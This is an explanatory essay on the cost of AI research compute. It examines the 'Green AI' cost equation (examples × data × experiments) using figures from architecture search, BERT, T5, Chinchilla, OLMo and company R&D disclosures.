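One objection to these prices is that they go out of date quickly. In OpenAI's *AI and Efficiency* (2020), Danny Hernandez (Amodei's co-author on the compute post) and Tom Brown measured how much compute it took to match an old system, rather than how much the best systems used. By 2019, researchers could train a network to AlexNet's accuracy with 1/44 of the compute AlexNet had needed in 2012, a halving every 16 months. Hardware improving at the pace of Moore's law would have made each operation 11 times cheaper over the same period. The two gains multiply, so the cost of an AlexNet-level result fell perhaps 480-fold in seven years.

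Go programs also became cheaper to train. Hernandez and Brown estimate that AlphaZero reached AlphaGo Zero's level a year later with an eighth of the compute. In May 2026, Eric Jang said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a strong Go program takes a few thousand dollars of rented computing. BERT became cheaper too, and by 2021 researchers could train a BERT model in 24 hours on eight GPUs. Even at $3 per GPU-hour, the top of the range that Denain and Wu assume for a much newer chip, that run would cost less than $600.

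Using models has also become cheaper. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price of a given level of language model performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, and that models small enough for a consumer GPU match frontier models within a year of their release. The undergraduate with a laptop described in "Green AI" can now run systems far more capable than those of 2019.

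But "Green AI" is about research that competes for the best result, where the falling cost of old results helps less. By 2019 an AlexNet-level network was no longer publishable, however cheap it had become. Hernandez and Brown say that a new capability first takes a great deal of compute and later becomes efficient. Their figures imply that the cost of matching a fixed result fell about 2.4-fold a year, the same rate at which Cottier and colleagues found the cost of training leading models to be rising. At that rate, a group with a thousandth of the leader's budget would have to wait about eight years to afford what the leader has just done, and by then the leader would be spending a thousand times more. The wait may well be shorter for language models, since the AlexNet figure comes from one image-recognition task. Followers also save on exploration, because they know what worked.

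### Who has the processors

Schwartz and Dodge later helped collect direct evidence on whether a lack of computing resources excludes researchers from some work. Lee, Puerto and colleagues (2023), in *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research*, surveyed language-processing researchers in July 2021 and received 312 responses. In the previous year, 57.4% had been unable to run experiments important to one of their projects because they lacked computing resources. Of the 229 who estimated how many GPUs they could use, 62% had fewer than eight. Fifteen people had more than 100 each, and together they had 85.6% of the total.

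In Lee and colleagues' survey, researchers at large companies had more GPUs on average, but there was no statistically significant difference between any two job groups. A few people with enormous resources accounted for most of the inequality. The groups were so small that the survey could easily have missed a real difference. Respondents also chose to take part, and people short of GPUs may have been more eager to answer. Nobody replied from Africa, although researchers in emerging economies were among the main concerns of "Green AI". The survey took place only once, so it cannot show whether access had become worse as prices rose.

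## The cost equation: examples, data and experiments

The price of one training run leaves out all the runs that came before it. Schwartz and colleagues included them in a short equation for the cost of a published result:

Cost(R) ∝ E · D · H

R is the result, such as a model's score on a test. E is the cost of processing one example, D is the size of the training dataset, and H is the number of hyperparameter experiments, or how many times the researchers train the model while developing it. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to".

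Cost is linear in each factor because training repeats the same work for every example and every experiment. Suppose training a network on one image takes a billion FLOP. One pass through a million images then takes 10^15 FLOP, and 20 such runs with different settings take 2 × 10^16. Doubling any one factor doubles the total, and doubling all three multiplies it by eight.

"Green AI" illustrates the rise in E with model sizes, which grew from about 350 million parameters in BERT-large to 175 billion in GPT-3. Parameter count is only a rough guide to the computing a model needs. Schwartz and his co-authors point out that AlexNet has more parameters than ResNet but needs far less computing. For D, the paper compares the 3 billion tokens (words or parts of words) in BERT's training text with 1 trillion for T5. For H, it cites a Google project that trained 12,800 networks and a DeepMind study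 that tried 1,500 hyperparameter settings.

In the DeepMind study *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) used an automatic tuner to find good settings for the LSTM, a type of network from 1997. The tuned LSTMs beat newer designs whose inventors had reported better results. The experiments showed that some apparent progress probably came from uneven tuning. The researchers also estimated that trying every combination of five values for six settings would have taken nearly 8,000 trials, but they calculated 6^5 instead of 5^6, which is 15,625.

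### The architecture search

The 12,800 networks come from Zoph and Le (2016), *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*. They built a small neural network, called a controller, that proposed designs for image-recognition networks. The system trained each design, tested it on held-out images, and used the score to improve the controller's later proposals. It trained 800 designs at a time on 800 GPUs. All 12,800 networks classified small photographs, although "Green AI" describes them as work on object detection and language modelling. A separate search for language models covered up to 15,000 designs.

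OpenAI assumed 10 billion multiply-and-add pairs per image, which makes 6 × 10^10 FLOP once the backward pass is included:

6 × 10^10 FLOP × 50,000 images × 50 passes = 1.5 × 10^17 FLOP per network

1.5 × 10^17 FLOP × 12,800 networks ≈ 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP, or 22 petaflop/s-days

AlexNet took 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP, so each of these networks needed only about a third as much. The search used as much compute as training AlexNet 4,000 times purely because of H. OpenAI's chart includes every experiment in the search but only one training run for AlexNet, so the two figures measure different things.

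The total is approximate. Zoph and Le trained on 45,000 images and held back the other 5,000, which lowers the total to 20 petaflop/s-days. Their networks also grew from 6 layers to 20 during the search, so the compute per image varied. OpenAI's alternative estimate of 31 petaflop/s-days assumes that the GPUs ran for four weeks. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018) gives three to four weeks, and three weeks would lower that estimate to 23.

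Even with all this computing, the search only roughly matched the best networks designed by people. Its best network had an error rate of 3.65%, compared with 3.74% and 3.46% for theirs. According to the survey, other researchers then quickly published many search methods that needed less computing.

### Diminishing returns

Schwartz and colleagues argue that increasing any of the three factors brings smaller and smaller gains. For E, they compare ResNet with ResNeXt, a later design that needs almost 35% more FLOP per image and is 0.5 points more accurate, a gain of about 1.2 points per doubling of compute. Between the 18-layer and 50-layer versions of ResNet, the gain was about 4.9 points per doubling, and between 50 and 152 layers it was 1.6. Returns on this test therefore fell faster than in a logarithmic relationship, which would give the same gain for every doubling. The ResNeXt comparison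 is weaker evidence because the two networks differ in design as well as compute.

The evidence on D is better. In *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining*, Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues (2018) trained networks at Facebook to predict the hashtags on up to 3.5 billion Instagram images, then tested them on standard image-recognition tasks. Each time they multiplied the number of images by a given factor, accuracy rose by roughly the same amount. Bigger networks gained more from extra data. Above a billion images the gains shrank, even on tests where scores had plenty of room to rise. One network that first trained on nearly a billion Instagram images reached 84.2% on ImageNet, the usual benchmark. The same network scored 4.6 points less when it trained only on ImageNet's own 1.28 million images, so the extra data added about half a point per doubling.

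Language models follow a similar pattern. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced Google's T5, compared a baseline model trained on 34 billion tokens with the same model trained on about a trillion. The average score on GLUE, a set of language tests, rose from 83.3 to 84.8. A version with better training methods scored 86.0 after the same trillion tokens, so the better methods added 1.2 points, almost as much as the 1.5 points gained by using 29 times more text.

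For H, the paper relies on *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019), which three of its own authors wrote with two colleagues. *Show Your Work* estimates the expected best score from *n* randomly chosen settings. If one trial has probability F of scoring no higher than some value, all *n* trials have probability F^n of doing so, and the expected best score is calculated from these probabilities. One test ran 50 trials for each of two text classifiers. A simple statistical model did better with fewer than about 10 trials, and a neural network did better with more.

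Random search necessarily has diminishing returns. A new trial helps only if it beats all the earlier ones, and the chance of that is 1 in 10 on the tenth trial and 1 in 100 on the hundredth. The expected number of improvements therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of trials, though the size of each improvement depends on the problem. Searches that use earlier results to choose new trials, like Zoph and Le's, can do better.

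This is weak evidence for a general law. Dodge and colleagues explicitly made no claim about results beyond the trials they ran. Their estimate cannot exceed the best score they observed, so their curves have to flatten. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the estimate is biased and found that it tends to be too low.

One example of poor returns on experiments is an architecture search described in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019). The search improved the best English-to-German translation score by only 0.1 points, at an estimated cost of about $150,000. That estimate is probably too high, because they seem to have priced one TPU core as a whole eight-core device. At Google's price per core, the search would have cost about $18,000.

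Rising costs alone don't show whether these gains are worth the money, because a point on a test has no fixed value. The Instagram result looks more impressive when expressed as errors, because the network's mistakes on ImageNet fell by more than a fifth. The choice of test matters too. Going from the 220-million-parameter T5 to the 11-billion-parameter version added 7.6 points on GLUE but 12.7 on the harder SuperGLUE, where the largest model came within a point of human performance.

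### What the equation leaves out

Schwartz and colleagues concede that the equation omits the number of epochs, or passes through the data. Google's researchers trained BERT for a million steps of up to 128,000 tokens each, which they describe as approximately 40 passes over 3.3 billion words. The true number may be lower, because they used sequences a quarter of the full length for 90% of the steps. If they kept the same number of sequences in each step, they trained BERT on about 43 billion tokens, or 13 passes.

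T5 processed somewhere between 8 and 23 times as many tokens as BERT during training. "Green AI" says that T5 trained on 300 times more data because it compares the trillion tokens T5 processed with the 3 billion in BERT's dataset. The same problem arises in the Instagram study by Mahajan and colleagues. Its largest dataset had about 2,900 times as many images as its smallest, but the network processed only 49 times as many images, because it went through the large dataset twice and the small one 120 times. The simplest fix is to let D stand for the number of examples processed, including repeats.

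H has a similar problem, because experiments differ in cost. Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, used the equation as the starting point for an account of the Allen Institute's OLMo models. Before the final training run of its 13-billion-parameter model, the institute did 156 development runs at that scale, which together used 116 megawatt-hours of electricity. The final run used 230. Counting runs makes H equal to 157, but the whole project used only 1.5 times as much electricity as the final run. A more accurate equation would add the runs up one by one:

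total training compute = sum over all runs of (FLOP per example × examples processed)

Another difficulty is that developers now tend to raise E and D together. In a standard language model, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, and the backward pass triples the work. This gives a common rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained over 400 models to find the best way to divide a fixed compute budget between parameters and training tokens. They concluded that developers should double the tokens whenever they double the parameters. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, which takes about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP at 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Chinchilla beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher,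 which had four times as many parameters but, according to *EfficientLLM* (2025), trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, training compute is 120 times the square of the number of parameters, so doubling the number of parameters quadruples the compute. Cost is still linear in E if D is fixed, but a developer following this ratio would increase D along with the size of the model.

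Many developers now train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this ratio gives the best model for a fixed training budget, and that training a small model for longer makes it cheaper to run afterwards. The Allen Institute's 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 trained on 4 trillion tokens, or about 570 per parameter. The equation includes the cost of that extra training but leaves out the later savings.

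### What experiments have cost

Strubell and colleagues made the first detailed count of a project's experiments, using the logs from developing their language-analysis system, LISA. They ran 4,789 training jobs over 172 days. The shortest crashed after three minutes, and the longest ran for nine days. Training the finished model once took 120 GPU-hours and cost $52 to $175 at cloud prices, while the whole project took 239,942 GPU-hours and would have cost $103,000 to $350,000. Buying enough GPUs would have cost about $145,000 plus electricity, by their estimate. Adapting the model to a new dataset would take an estimated 24 runs and cost $1,200 to $4,200.

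In *The Cost of Training NLP Models*, Sharir and colleagues (2020) estimated training costs using internal data from AI21 Labs, an Israeli AI company. They estimated $10,000 for one run of a 340-million-parameter BERT and up to $200,000 with experiments. For a 1.5-billion-parameter version, the range was $80,000 to $1.6 million. The top of each range is 20 times the bottom because they assumed two configurations with ten runs each. For T5, they estimated well over $1.3 million for one run of the largest model and perhaps $10 million for the project, including hundreds of smaller runs.

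More recent figures come from company accounts. Denain and Wu compared OpenAI with MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their research spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax spent $141 million on computing for research and development in a year, and Z.ai spent $216 million, compared with $5 billion at OpenAI in 2024. The table shows how much of each total went on final training runs.

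| Project or developer | Unit | Final runs as a share of the total | Total divided by final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA, 2018 | GPU-hours | 0.05% | 2,000 |
| T5, 2019 | Estimated cloud price | about 13% | about 8 |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Spending | 9.6% | 10 |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | Spending | 12.3% | 8 |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | Spending | 22.6% | 4 |
| Allen Institute, OLMo models | Electricity | 67% | 1.5 |

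Each LISA run was so cheap that its creators could repeat it thousands of times, which nobody does with a run that costs millions. Sharir and colleagues note that teams can save a lot by doing most of their experiments on small models and training the large one only after finding good settings. As E and D grew, H, counted in full-size runs, had to shrink.

The other rows are harder to compare. OpenAI's total includes basic research, the generation of artificial training data and models it never released. The Allen Institute's count of final runs includes several models that it trained only for internal experiments. Counting those as development lowers the final runs' share from 67% to 60%. Spending also overstates the amount of computing done in experiments, because processors sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

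The company figures are uncertain too. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's total comes from investor documents that included projections for the last quarter of 2024. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a guess about its video models and falls to 12.2% without them. Denain and Wu expected followers to need fewer experiments than leaders. MiniMax fits that expectation and Z.ai doesn't, but they consider three companies too few to settle the question.

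The equation also leaves out deployment. Morrison and colleagues simulated users chatting with the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and found that it would have to answer between 1 billion and 21 billion requests before the emissions from answering them matched those from training. They think a popular service could handle a few billion requests within weeks or months. At OpenAI, inference cost $1.8 billion in 2024, about a quarter of its computing bill. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its computing roughly evenly between inference and research in 2025. Its total capacity more than quadrupled that year, so research probably still received more computing than in 2024.
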